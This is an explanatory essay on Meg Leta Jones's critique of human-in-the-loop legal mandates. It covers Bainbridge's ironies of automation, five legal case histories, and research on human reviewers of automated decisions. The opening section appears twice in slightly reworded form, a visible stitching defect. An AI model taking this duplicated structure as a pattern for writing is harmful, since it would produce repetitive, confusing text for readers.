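# Meg Leta Jones's "The Ironies of Automation Law" and human-in-the-loop mandates

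## What Jones argues and the engineering theory behind it

A human-in-the-loop mandate is a legal rule that a person must take part in an automated decision, review it, or be able to override it. The "loop" comes from control engineering, where a system measures something, acts, and feeds the result back into its next action. A human in the loop takes part in that cycle or can step into it. Lawmakers tend to write such rules when a machine seems to be the source of a problem, and they often hand the task to a machine when people seem to be the source. Meg Leta Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, argued that both approaches tend to leave the value the law was supposed to protect, such as safety or privacy, worse protected.

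Jones argues that lawmakers look at what the machine can do and neglect how people work with it. She calls this an automation-centred approach and finds it in five bodies of law, covering railway couplers, police searches, traffic cameras, robocalls and automated decisions in Europe. She wants lawmakers to consider the whole sociotechnical system, meaning the people, the machines and their setting, all of which depend on each other. She is as critical of laws that remove people as of laws that require them.

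Jones was an assistant professor of communication, culture and technology at Georgetown University when the article came out. She first presented the argument in April 2014, under the name Meg Leta Ambrose, in a draft called "Regulating the Loop" at We Robot, a conference on robots and law. The organisers published the abstract in *Meg Leta Ambrose on "Regulating the Loop"* (We Robot, 2014). A five-page version, *The law and the loop* (Ambrose, 2014), followed at an engineering-ethics symposium in Chicago that May. The full article appeared in the Fall 2015 issue of the *Vanderbilt Journal of Entertainment & Technology Law*. The journal's online repository recommends a citation dated 2020, but the correct year is 2015.

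In the Chicago abstract, Jones, then writing as Ambrose, said that the five cases reveal "a dangerous trend". She softened this claim in the 2015 article, conceding that the cases "may not reflect a general policy trend" and saying only that they show an approach to avoid.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Jones takes her title and much of her reasoning from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about people who run industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, restate her definition more sharply, as a solution that makes the problem worse. Jones needs the sharper definition because a law that merely achieves little would not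 be ironic.

Bainbridge starts with the designer, who wants to eliminate the operator because he thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient. But designers also make mistakes, which can be a major cause of trouble in a running plant. The operator is still left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. Mostly, the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

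Monitoring an automated process can leave an operator poorly prepared to take it over. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent long enough only watching may perform like a novice. His knowledge of the plant also fades, because people retrieve best what they use often. He also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must step in suddenly has no time to do this. When an operator has to take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so he ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

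Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make the operator write down readings, but people can do this without noticing what the numbers are. Bainbridge also raises a deeper difficulty, which I think matters most for law, though she was not writing about law.

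## What Jones argues and the engineering theory behind it

A human-in-the-loop mandate is a legal rule that a person must take part in an automated decision, review it, or be able to override it. The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where a system measures something, acts, and feeds the result back into its next action. Lawmakers tend to write such rules when a machine seems to be causing a problem, and they often hand the task to a machine when people seem to be causing it. Meg Leta Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, argued that both approaches tend to leave the value the law was supposed to protect, such as safety or privacy, worse protected.

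Jones argues that lawmakers look at what the machine can do and neglect how people work with it. She calls this an automation-centred approach and finds it in five bodies of law, on railway couplers, police searches, traffic cameras, robocalls and automated decisions in Europe. She wants lawmakers to think in terms of a sociotechnical system, a single system of people, machines and their setting, all of which depend on each other. She criticises laws that remove people as strongly as laws that require them.

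Jones was an assistant professor of communication, culture and technology at Georgetown University when the article came out. She first presented the argument in April 2014, under the name Meg Leta Ambrose, in a draft called "Regulating the Loop" at We Robot, a conference on robots and law. The organisers printed the abstract in *Meg Leta Ambrose on "Regulating the Loop"* (We Robot, 2014). A five-page version, *The law and the loop* (Ambrose, 2014), followed at an engineering-ethics symposium in Chicago that May. The full article is in the Fall 2015 issue of the *Vanderbilt Journal of Entertainment & Technology Law*. The journal's online repository recommends a citation dated 2020, but the correct year is 2015.

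Jones later softened one claim. In the Chicago abstract, writing as Ambrose, she said that the five cases reveal "a dangerous trend". In the 2015 article, she conceded that they "may not reflect a general policy trend" and said only that they show an approach to avoid.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Jones takes her title and much of her reasoning from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about people who run industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, define it more sharply as a solution that makes the problem worse. Jones needs the sharper definition because a law that merely achieves little would not be ironic.

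Bainbridge argues that designers who try to eliminate the operator, whom they consider unreliable and inefficient, run into two problems. Their own mistakes can be a major cause of trouble in a running plant, and the operator still has to do whatever they could not work out how to automate. The remaining tasks are an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

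Taking over from an automated system is hard. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent enough time only watching may perform like a novice. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who must step in suddenly doesn't have that time. And when an operator has to take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so the operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

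Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance research, published in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

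Another difficulty is especially important for law. The company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. If the machine weighs more factors than he can, and does so faster, he cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". One remedy she considers is to make the computer use methods and a speed that a person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

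Together, these points imply that the best systems create the hardest jobs for their operators. The more rarely a machine fails, the less practice its operator gets, so Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems "may need" the greatest investment in training. In her summary, Jones drops the "may" and says they require it. She also changes the designer's motive from eliminating the operator to making the operator's life easier. The kinder motive suits her purpose because the lawmakers she has in mind mean well.

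Jones uses four terms from later research to describe what goes wrong for the person in this position. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. Complacency is relying on the machine so heavily that a person stops checking it. Situational awareness is a person's grasp of the surroundings and of what the system is doing, which an operator who only watches tends to lose. Skill degradation is the loss of ability through disuse.

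An airliner accident shows how some of these combine. Barry Strauch, formerly of the US National Transportation Safety Board, retells it in a tribute to Bainbridge, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017). A Boeing 747-SP was cruising at 41,000 feet from Taipei to San Francisco when one of its four engines lost power. The autopilot held the course by steering harder and harder against the uneven thrust. When it reached its limit, it sounded an alert and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a steep spiralling dive. The crew regained control seconds before the aircraft would have hit the sea. Investigators faulted the captain for failing to monitor his instruments, which looks like complacency. The crew also lost situational awareness, since they did not at first understand what was happening. Bainbridge had written that automatic control can "camouflage"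 a failure by correcting for its effects until they are beyond control.

Strauch picked his accidents with hindsight, though, so they cannot show how often automation causes trouble compared with how often it prevents it. Bainbridge's own evidence on whether automation helps is mixed. She cites a cockpit-simulator study by Ephrath and Young in which people did better by hand on a single control task but better with the autopilot in a complex cockpit environment.

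### The Fitts list

Bainbridge was also arguing against an older way of dividing work between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, by Henneman, Frick and colleagues. It contains eleven statements about whether people or machines perform a given function better. In six of them, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal over long periods, reasoning from particulars to general rules, and exercising judgement. In the other five, machines are better at acting quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once. Engineers later nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for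 "men are better at, machines are better at". Read literally, it means automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people.

The list's two columns are not independent. Bainbridge objected that the list takes no account of how person and computer fit together, or of how to keep up the person's skill and motivation once the machine does the easy parts. Dekker and Woods (2002) went further in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, arguing that automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so no list can settle in advance who should do what. They proposed asking instead how to make people and machines work well together. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list.

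Jones's sharpest criticism is that policy still follows the design thinking of the 1950s and 1960s. She argues that engineers began adopting human-centred design in the 1980s, while lawmakers continued to assign each task to either a human or a machine.

This history is a little unfair to the 1950s. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou (2011) found most of Bainbridge's worries already in the 1951 report. Fitts and his colleagues urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when they broke down. They warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose skill in manual control, and they wanted human roles to be active. De Winter and Dodou also defend the list as a simple theory that predicts fairly well which tasks end up automated. Jones cites their paper for the criticisms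 of the list but leaves out the defence. Her criticism still holds against applying the list literally, but she cannot claim that nobody in 1951 recognized these problems.

### Always in the loop

Jones's other main argument for her thesis is that a human is always in the loop. She explains this with a model by the engineering psychologists Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who split any task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. Sheridan and Verplank had earlier set out ten levels of automation. At level one the computer offers no help. At level five it acts if the person approves, at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level ten it decides everything and ignores the person.

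Jones uses the elevator as her example. She argues that automation did not remove the human from it, though people often say it did because elevators no longer have operators. The passenger still decides where to go and presses the button, so the machine has taken over only the last stage, carrying out the decision. Its designers still have to make buttons that people understand and a mechanism that someone can repair.

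That is a good correction to the idea that automation makes people disappear, but it is true partly because Jones defines the loop so widely that it includes anyone who uses a system or can intervene in it. A person who applies for a loan and is automatically refused has used the lender's system, so they are in its loop. People who demand human review of loan refusals want someone with the authority to change the answer. So the fact that a human is always in the loop doesn't necessarily make a mandate redundant. But it does mean that a mandate requiring only "a human" leaves out most of what matters, such as which person is involved, at which stage, and whether they must approve each decision or can veto it within a time limit.

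Bainbridge also expected people to remain in automated systems because some tasks would cost too much to automate and the public would refuse to accept some dangerous systems with nobody in them. Either reason could weaken with time. Jones accepts that high automation is sometimes right. Control rods in a nuclear plant, for example, drop automatically in an emergency because no operator could reliably react in time. But an anaesthetist works with less automation to stay familiar with a system she may have to take over.

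### The argument, and two claims inside it

Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. How well an automated system works depends on how its people and machines work together.
2. People never drop out of such a system. At the least, someone uses it or steps in when it fails.
3. A law that looks only at the machine's capabilities, and adds or removes a person in response, rearranges a relationship its drafters have not examined.
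4. The person's existing role may have been what kept the system reliable.
5. So such a law tends to leave the value it was meant to serve less protected.

Jones concludes that lawmakers should work with designers and users from the start, and she offers seven principles for doing so. Her argument is weakest between steps four and five. "May have been" supports only the claim that a rearrangement made in ignorance can do harm, since it might also turn out well. She needs the case histories to show that it tends to do harm.

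Jones also makes two claims about Bainbridge that are easy to confuse. Her main claim is an analogy in which lawmakers repeat the designers' mistake. Like the designers, they focus on the machine, neglect the people around it, and get the opposite of what they wanted. The analogy does not depend on operators becoming bored or losing their skills. For example, a court that decides a machine alone cannot invade anyone's privacy may encourage mass surveillance even if human overseers stay alert. Jones also suggests that law may directly push design in an automation-centred direction, even when the designer intended otherwise, but she offers this as a possibility.

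Supporting the analogy would require legal histories showing that the drafters reasoned from the machine's capabilities, that the value the law was meant to protect fared worse than it would have without the law, and that this happened because the drafters neglected the human side. A good test would also compare these laws with ones that did consider the human side, and would choose cases without favouring failures.

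Jones's causal claim is narrower, and she makes it more briefly. She argues that a legally required overseer has the same problems as an operator, so a person supervising a machine that is usually right will defer to it, lose track of what is happening and miss the errors. She writes that requiring a human in or out of the loop can be an ineffective form of accountability and can create safety issues. Her cases hardly test this claim, because only the European law, out of the five, gives anyone a right to have a person look at a machine's decision. A proper test would compare the same decisions made by the machine alone, by a person alone, and by a person reviewing the machine, counting both the errors that reviewers catch and the correct answers they replace with wrong ones. The reviewers would need realistic workloads and real authority to overrule the machine.

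Only part of Bainbridge's account is likely to apply to office decisions. Her operators watched a continuous process for rare failures and had to act fast. A caseworker reviewing a refused benefit claim works from a file and doesn't have to keep watch for half an hour or stabilise a plant. Bainbridge ends by saying that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers". But the caseworker still has to do what she called impossible, which is to judge the output of a machine that was installed because it was supposed to judge better.

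## The five legal case histories and how well they support her

Jones picked laws old enough to show results and left out newer ones, such as those on commercial drones and automated trading. She argues that each of her five laws left the value it was meant to protect more vulnerable or its goal further out of reach. Only the cases on railway couplers and traffic cameras include accident data.

### Railway couplers

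In the early 1890s, American railway workers joined most freight cars with a link and a pin, which required going between moving cars. According to McDonald's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993), people often judged a trainman's experience by how many fingers he had lost. In 1893, one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died. That year Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which required power brakes, handholds, and couplers that locked on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. Railroads had until January 1898 to comply, but regulators granted extensions until August 1900.

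Jones argues that Congress saw people getting hurt doing a task that a machine could do, automated it, and overlooked how the workers dealt with the cars and with each other. Her figures come from an article by the historian Steven Usselman. In 1894, one railway employee in 428 died at work and one in 33 was injured. After the railways complied, the figures were one in 357 and one in 19, increases of about 20% in the death rate and 74% in the injury rate.

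These rates can't show what effect the couplers had, because they cover all railway employees and all kinds of accident, including derailments and collisions. There is also no comparison group to show what would have happened without the law. The change in the death rate also depends on the starting year. Jones starts from 1894, a slack year in which the railways employed 11% fewer trainmen than in 1893. For 1893, the year the law passed, McDonald gives rates of one in 320 for deaths and one in 28 for injuries. Measured from 1893, the death rate fell by about 10%, though the injury rate still rose by about 47%.

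Jones's later figures match one set of official totals for 1904, but the government's accident bulletins gave lower numbers for that year. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1978) used the bulletin numbers in *Historical Industry and Safety Overview*. They work out to one death per 425 employees and one injury per 31, almost the same as Jones's rates for 1894. The two counts evidently included different accidents, so much of the rise she reports could come from a change in what railways reported.

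Accidents during coupling are a better test. McDonald reprints yearly counts from a trade journal, the *Railway Age Gazette*, which give these rates:

| Year | Trainmen employed | Coupling deaths per 1,000 trainmen | Coupling injuries per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1902 | 225,422 | 0.63 | 10.9 |
| 1904 | 253,834 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
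| 1908 | 281,645 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

Between 1894 and 1904, the years Jones compares, the coupling injury rate fell by 60%. The death rate fell by only 6%, because it had climbed again after 1902. From 1893 to 1908, deaths fell by 59% and injuries by 77%. The *Gazette* suggested that better reporting had hidden some of the improvement.

The law did not cause all of this. The economic historian Mark Aldrich explains in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that railways began installing the new couplers and brakes after 1888, partly because they raised productivity. His figures show coupling deaths per thousand American trainmen falling from 1.73 in 1889 to 1.20 in 1895 and 0.78 in 1901. More than half of that fall came before 1895, well before the deadline. British trainmen are the closest thing to a comparison group, and their rate fell more slowly, from 0.94 to 0.74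 over the same twelve years.

Aldrich's figures also suggest how Jones's totals could rise even though the couplers worked. Between 1895 and 1901, American trainmen died less often from coupling and from braking accidents, in which they fell off cars or hit overhead obstructions. But their death rate from everything else rose from about 2.8 to 4.5 per thousand. The new equipment may have let companies run heavier or faster trains, which then killed people in other ways. That would be a real irony of the kind Jones describes, but neither she nor Aldrich shows that it happened.

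Jones says safety improved once the railways took a more comprehensive approach. The Chicago and North Western started a "Safety First" programme in 1910, other large railways followed, and employee injuries and deaths fell by 75% between 1920 and 1940. The Office of Technology Assessment instead gives much of the credit for the lower death rates of the 1920s to the early safety laws, several of which simply made railways use available technology. Aldrich emphasises financial incentives. A 1908 liability law gave managers a reason to care about safety by raising the cost of a worker's death to the railway from perhaps $200 to $2,000.

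In 1893 Congress addressed workers' legal rights as well as the machine. Courts at the time often refused compensation to injured workers on the ground that they had accepted the risks of the job. The Act barred railways from using that defence when their unlawful equipment hurt an employee, even one who knew about the equipment and kept working.

### Red-light cameras

Some American states let a camera enforce red lights with no officer present, usually for a slightly lower penalty than an officer would impose, while others prohibit this. Nevada allows the equipment only in an officer's hands or in a police vehicle or building. States that allow the cameras want fewer collisions. Jones accepts that cameras reduce red-light running, but she says that many intersections have become more dangerous because drivers brake differently and get hit from behind. Her source is a 2013 *Wall Street Journal*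 column. When she sums up her cases, she says without qualification that automated enforcement resulted in more accidents.

Houston is a good test because its voters ended the city's camera programme in a referendum. The economists Gallagher and Fisher (2020), in *Criminal Deterrence when There Are Offsetting Risks*, used twelve years of police accident records to see what changed. They expected two opposite effects. A driver who fears a fine is more likely to stop, which should prevent crashes with cross traffic. But the same driver will also stop when stopping is risky, for instance with another car close behind.

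They found that the cameras changed the mix of accidents, but found no evidence of fewer total accidents or injuries. Claims Journal's *Analysis Shows Red Light Cameras Don't Reduce Crashes or Improve Public Safety* (2018) reported figures from an earlier draft. Installing the cameras led to 18% more non-angle accidents, a category that includes rear-end crashes. Removing them led to 26% more angle accidents, such as T-bone collisions.

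Angle crashes rose 26% after the cameras were removed, which means the cameras had been preventing about a fifth of them. Taken at face value, the two estimates imply that cameras reduce total crashes only where angle crashes would otherwise exceed about 47% of the total. Non-angle crashes were more common in Houston, so the researchers thought the cameras had probably increased total crashes. In the published abstract, they claim only that they found no evidence of a reduction.

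Injuries matter more than the number of crashes. T-bone collisions are among the most dangerous, so a city could have more crashes but fewer injuries if fewer of those crashes were T-bones. Gallagher and Fisher found no evidence of this in Houston, although injury crashes were too rare for a firm conclusion.

Loftis, Ksiazkiewicz and Stein reached the opposite conclusion about the same city in *Report on the Effects of Houston-area Red Light Monitoring Cameras*. Using seven years of data, they estimated that a single camera reduced collisions at an intersection by almost 30% on average, and that the effect lasted. Studies of installation can overstate the benefit because cities tend to put cameras where there have recently been many crashes, and some of those places would have improved anyway. The referendum removed all the cameras at once, for reasons unrelated to the latest crash count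 at any one corner, so Gallagher and Fisher's result is probably more reliable. But it covers only one city, and the balance between the two kinds of crash will differ elsewhere.

Jones is right that a law's drafters can miss how drivers will respond, but it is less clear that automation caused the harm. If a police officer stood at the corner and ticketed every offender, drivers would have the same reason to brake hard. The harm seems to come from making the fine more certain, which a camera does cheaply.

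Texas banned the cameras in 2019, according to the American Economic Association. Gallagher told the association that cameras could still help at intersections where T-bone collisions are frequent year after year. He would rather redesign those intersections, for example as roundabouts, which is close to what Jones recommends.

### Police searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable government searches. Jones argues that courts have held that a search begins only when information reaches a human. On that view, a machine alone cannot invade anyone's privacy, and an agency may gather as much data as it likes as long as no human looks at it. She counts this among the cases that take the human out of the loop, because agencies have a legal reason to keep their staff away from the data.

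Her main authority is *United States v. Karo* (1984), which concerned a homing beacon that agents had hidden in a container. The Supreme Court held that handing the container to the suspect did not invade his privacy, but that monitoring the beacon later did. It compared the unmonitored beacon to a powerful microphone that a police officer carries down the street switched off. The comparison doesn't quite support Jones's reading, because a microphone that is off gathers nothing, while the systems that worry her record everyone and store the results. Her other leading case, *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), held that agents who pointed a thermal imager at a house had searched it. People were reading the imager, so the Court did not have to decide how to treat a machine working alone.

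Jones concedes that the question is unsettled. Her best evidence that the distinction between machine processing and human access affected real surveillance is the National Security Agency's rulebook, which counted electronic data as "collected" only once it was in intelligible form. She infers that the agency saw no problem with gathering and processing communications until a person had them in readable form. The rulebook shows that government lawyers relied on the distinction, but not that the agency would have gathered less under a different reading of the Constitution.

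The Supreme Court has strengthened the protection of location data since Jones wrote. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it held that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of a person's phone location records from a wireless company. It went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery had a warrant that required Google to hand over data on phones within 150 metres of the bank. Google supplied anonymous records for 19 users, then fuller records for nine, and finally the names of three. The Court rejected the government's argument that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search, and left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

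Both rulings concern data that police accessed or acquired, so neither holds that a computer conducts a search when it scans records that no officer sees. But the reasoning in *Chatrie* moves closer to Jones's view. The majority wrote that choosing to review only a few hours does not make the invasion smaller, because officers could have reviewed any of them. Lower courts remain divided over how to treat scans of large databases. In *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, the legal scholar Kerr (2026) still argues that the answer should depend on "what information is exposed to human observation", which is the view Jones criticised in 2015.

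The number of these warrants grew quickly while the law was uncertain. Google received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it began storing the location data on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer supply that data in response to such warrants. This engineering decision closed off a source of data a year before the Court ruled, which fits Jones's view that privacy depends on design as well as legal doctrine.

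### Robocalls

Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in 1991, after complaints that automatic diallers could intrude on far more homes than human callers. When Jones wrote, telemarketers needed a person's written consent before using an autodialler or an artificial or recorded voice. Political campaigns could dial any number by hand but needed consent to make automated calls to mobile phones.

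Jones argues that people object to unwanted calls, whoever or whatever makes them. She thinks regulators should enforce the recipient's choice and stop distinguishing between human and machine callers. In her view, the distinction makes it harder for candidates with little money to reach voters and still lets humans make unwanted calls.

But there was a reason for the distinction. A dialler can make calls faster than any room full of people, and Jones reports that this is why automated calls came under scrutiny. A judge she quotes also pointed out that a human caller would realise that a phone number had passed to someone else, while a dialler would go on calling. The law also leaves recipients a choice, since it allows the calls if they consent. Jones offers no figures on unwanted calls before and after 1991, so her case does not show that the Act made anything worse.

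A later ruling supports her better than her own examples do. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), a man complained that Facebook kept texting him login alerts although he had no account. The Supreme Court held that equipment is an autodialler under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act only if it can use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce the numbers it calls. Facebook's system sent texts to stored numbers, so the restriction did not apply. The man's protection depended on how the machine picked his number, although the texts were just as much of a nuisance either way. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Act, which extended protection to a new kind of call but kept the distinction between human and machine that Jones objects to.

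### Automated decisions in Europe

Article 15 of the European Data Protection Directive of 1995 gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covered decisions that evaluated someone's personal characteristics, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work, and that had legal or other significant effects. Jones says this was in practice a right to have a human in the loop, though exceptions weakened it considerably.

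She makes two objections. The first is that the right did little to reduce bias and error, because people are biased and make mistakes too. The second comes closer to a real irony. One reason to automate decisions is to treat everyone alike, but a person who can opt out of the automated system may get the favourable treatment that people like him have always had. For example, a bank manager might waive the rules for a customer who reminds him of himself.

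Both objections are plausible, but Jones gives no outcome data for either. She does not say how many people used the right, who they were, or how often a human changed the result. She also describes the law inconsistently. She first says it was less disruptive than an outright ban on automated decisions, but in her summary she refers to "bans" that protected against neither human nor machine error.

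The word "solely" may create a simpler weakness. A lender could try to avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommended. The right would then fail because it required too little of the human, and a stricter rule about what the employee had to do might fix it. The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the Directive, kept a version of the right, so it still matters what such reviewers achieve.

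### Testing the cases against her definition

The railway case is the only one where Jones gives before-and-after numbers, and it fits her definition poorly. The totals she cites got worse, but the accidents that the couplers were meant to prevent became less common. The camera case fits better. Houston's cameras seem to have reduced one kind of crash but increased another, so the policy failed to give the city the safety it wanted. There is no firm evidence, though, that it left people in more danger than before.

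In the other three cases, Jones argues from doctrine or from the law's ineffectiveness. On searches, she makes a reasonable argument that people have less privacy than they would under a stricter reading of the Fourth Amendment. But under her definition, they must have less than before the law intervened, and she has no measure of that. On robocalls, the harm she identifies is mostly to political campaigning, while Congress wanted to protect privacy at home. On Europe, she shows at most that a right was weak, and people can still be slightly better off with a weak right than with none.

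None of the five cases clearly shows the irony as Jones defines it, and she concedes that they may not reflect a general trend.

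## Studies of people who oversee automated decisions

Jones's causal claim is that a person the law puts in charge of a machine will often fail at the job. Whether that is true depends partly on the job. Some laws are meant to have a reviewer catch the machine's mistakes, and others to have someone listen to the person affected. A reviewer can do one well and the other badly.

### What the human is for

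Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) keeps the 1995 Directive's restriction on significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

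The Court of Justice of the European Union has made it harder to avoid Article 22 by arguing that a decision is not based "solely" on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay loans and sold the scores to lenders. It argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A score can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The Court did not specify how heavily the lender must rely on the score.

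In a Dutch case, four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud. Turki (2026) recounts in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of them. Uber had not heard the drivers' side or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

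The European Commission proposed weakening Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. At present, a company that says it must automate a decision to perform a contract may have to explain why a person could not make the decision equally well. Under the proposal, automation could count as necessary even if a person could make the decision equally well. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objects that this would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. An early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, seemed to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, but Parliament was still discussing the proposal in mid-November, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

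### The dignity defence

In a 2017 article, *The right to a human in the loop*, Jones compared European and American data protection law. She found that European law uses a human in the loop to protect the dignity of the person being judged, while American law has tended to promote full automation as fair and objective.

The strongest version of this defence is that an agency that refuses someone's benefits owes that person reasons. The claimant should be able to tell a human what the file leaves out, and that human should be able to understand it, change the outcome and answer for the decision. A computer can process the claimant's statement but can't take responsibility for the outcome. On this view, leaving the decision to even a perfectly accurate machine would wrong the claimant, much as convicting a guilty man without a trial would wrong him. The argument doesn't require the human to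 be more accurate than the machine, so Jones's 2015 objection that people are also biased and make mistakes does not answer it.

But the defence depends on reviewers thinking carefully about each case. A reviewer who approves whatever the computer recommends gives the claimant no real hearing, so automation bias would undermine a right based on dignity as well as one based on accuracy.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Huq argues that there is no good general case for such a right. He considers four possible grounds and thinks none of them justifies a general right: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and getting reasons, the demand that officials reason about each case individually, and harm to society at large. He also thinks the contrast between human and machine decisions is less clear than it looks, because people design and train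 the machine, so the dispute is about when they get involved. He would rather people had a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

Huq gives one example that favors automated decisions and another that shows the need for human review. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was good at locating defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer. This is a good argument for the machine, but the choice of which pipes to dig up doesn't affect anyone's dignity. In the other example, Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one official took the trouble to look. Calibration describes how a system performs over many cases, and even a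 well-calibrated system will get some people wrong. Those people still need someone to complain to, though a right of appeal might meet that need without a right to a human decision from the start.

### When a reviewer reduces errors

A reviewer improves accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces, so both must be counted. A hypothetical agency makes 10,000 automated decisions, 500 of them wrong. A reviewer checks them all, correcting 40% of the errors but wrongly reversing 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions. She fixes 200 errors and introduces 285, leaving the agency with 585 errors instead of 500.

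A reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

catch rate × error rate > false-reversal rate × (1 − error rate).

In the example, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.0285. To break even, the reviewer would have to catch 57% of the errors or cut her false reversal rate to about 2.1%. For yes-or-no decisions, the condition means that more than half of her reversals must be right, but in this example only 41% are.

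The same reviewer would be useful with a less accurate machine. If 10% of the decisions were wrong, she would reduce the total from 1,000 errors to 870. If only 1% were wrong, she would raise it from 100 to 357. This is close to Bainbridge's point that the best systems create the hardest jobs, but here the result is worse because the reviewer has more correct decisions to spoil, not because she has become less skilled or attentive.

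The result also depends on which cases the reviewer sees. Suppose she hears only 1,000 appeals, and the machine was wrong in 300 of them. At the same rates, she corrects 120 errors and adds 21, which leaves the agency with 401. People who know that the machine got their case wrong have a reason to appeal, so review on request can improve accuracy even where reviewing every case would reduce it. These totals give every error equal weight, but an agency might reasonably accept more errors overall if the reviewer prevented the worst ones.

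### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, asked whether there is evidence that people can do what such policies expect of them. He searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, and read academic and press coverage of AI regulation. He also collected manuals, policies and court cases about two controversial kinds of American risk assessment, used in criminal justice and child welfare. He kept 41 documents that gave an official mandate or guidance on human oversight: 23 laws or bills, 8 guidance documents, and 10 documents about the risk assessments. The sample was not random, so these proportions do not describe policies in general.

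Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made solely by machine. Green notes the risk of token reviewers and points out that humans already make the final decision with most high-stakes government algorithms, so the restriction does not affect them. He is also sceptical of review on request, since many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for it.

Another fourteen documents emphasise human discretion, and Green cites evidence of people both trusting automated systems too much and overriding them. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode a risk assessment's recommendation to release a defendant, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green considers these overrides harmful. The racial disparity supports his view, but it is hard to say how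 many of the detentions were mistakes, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

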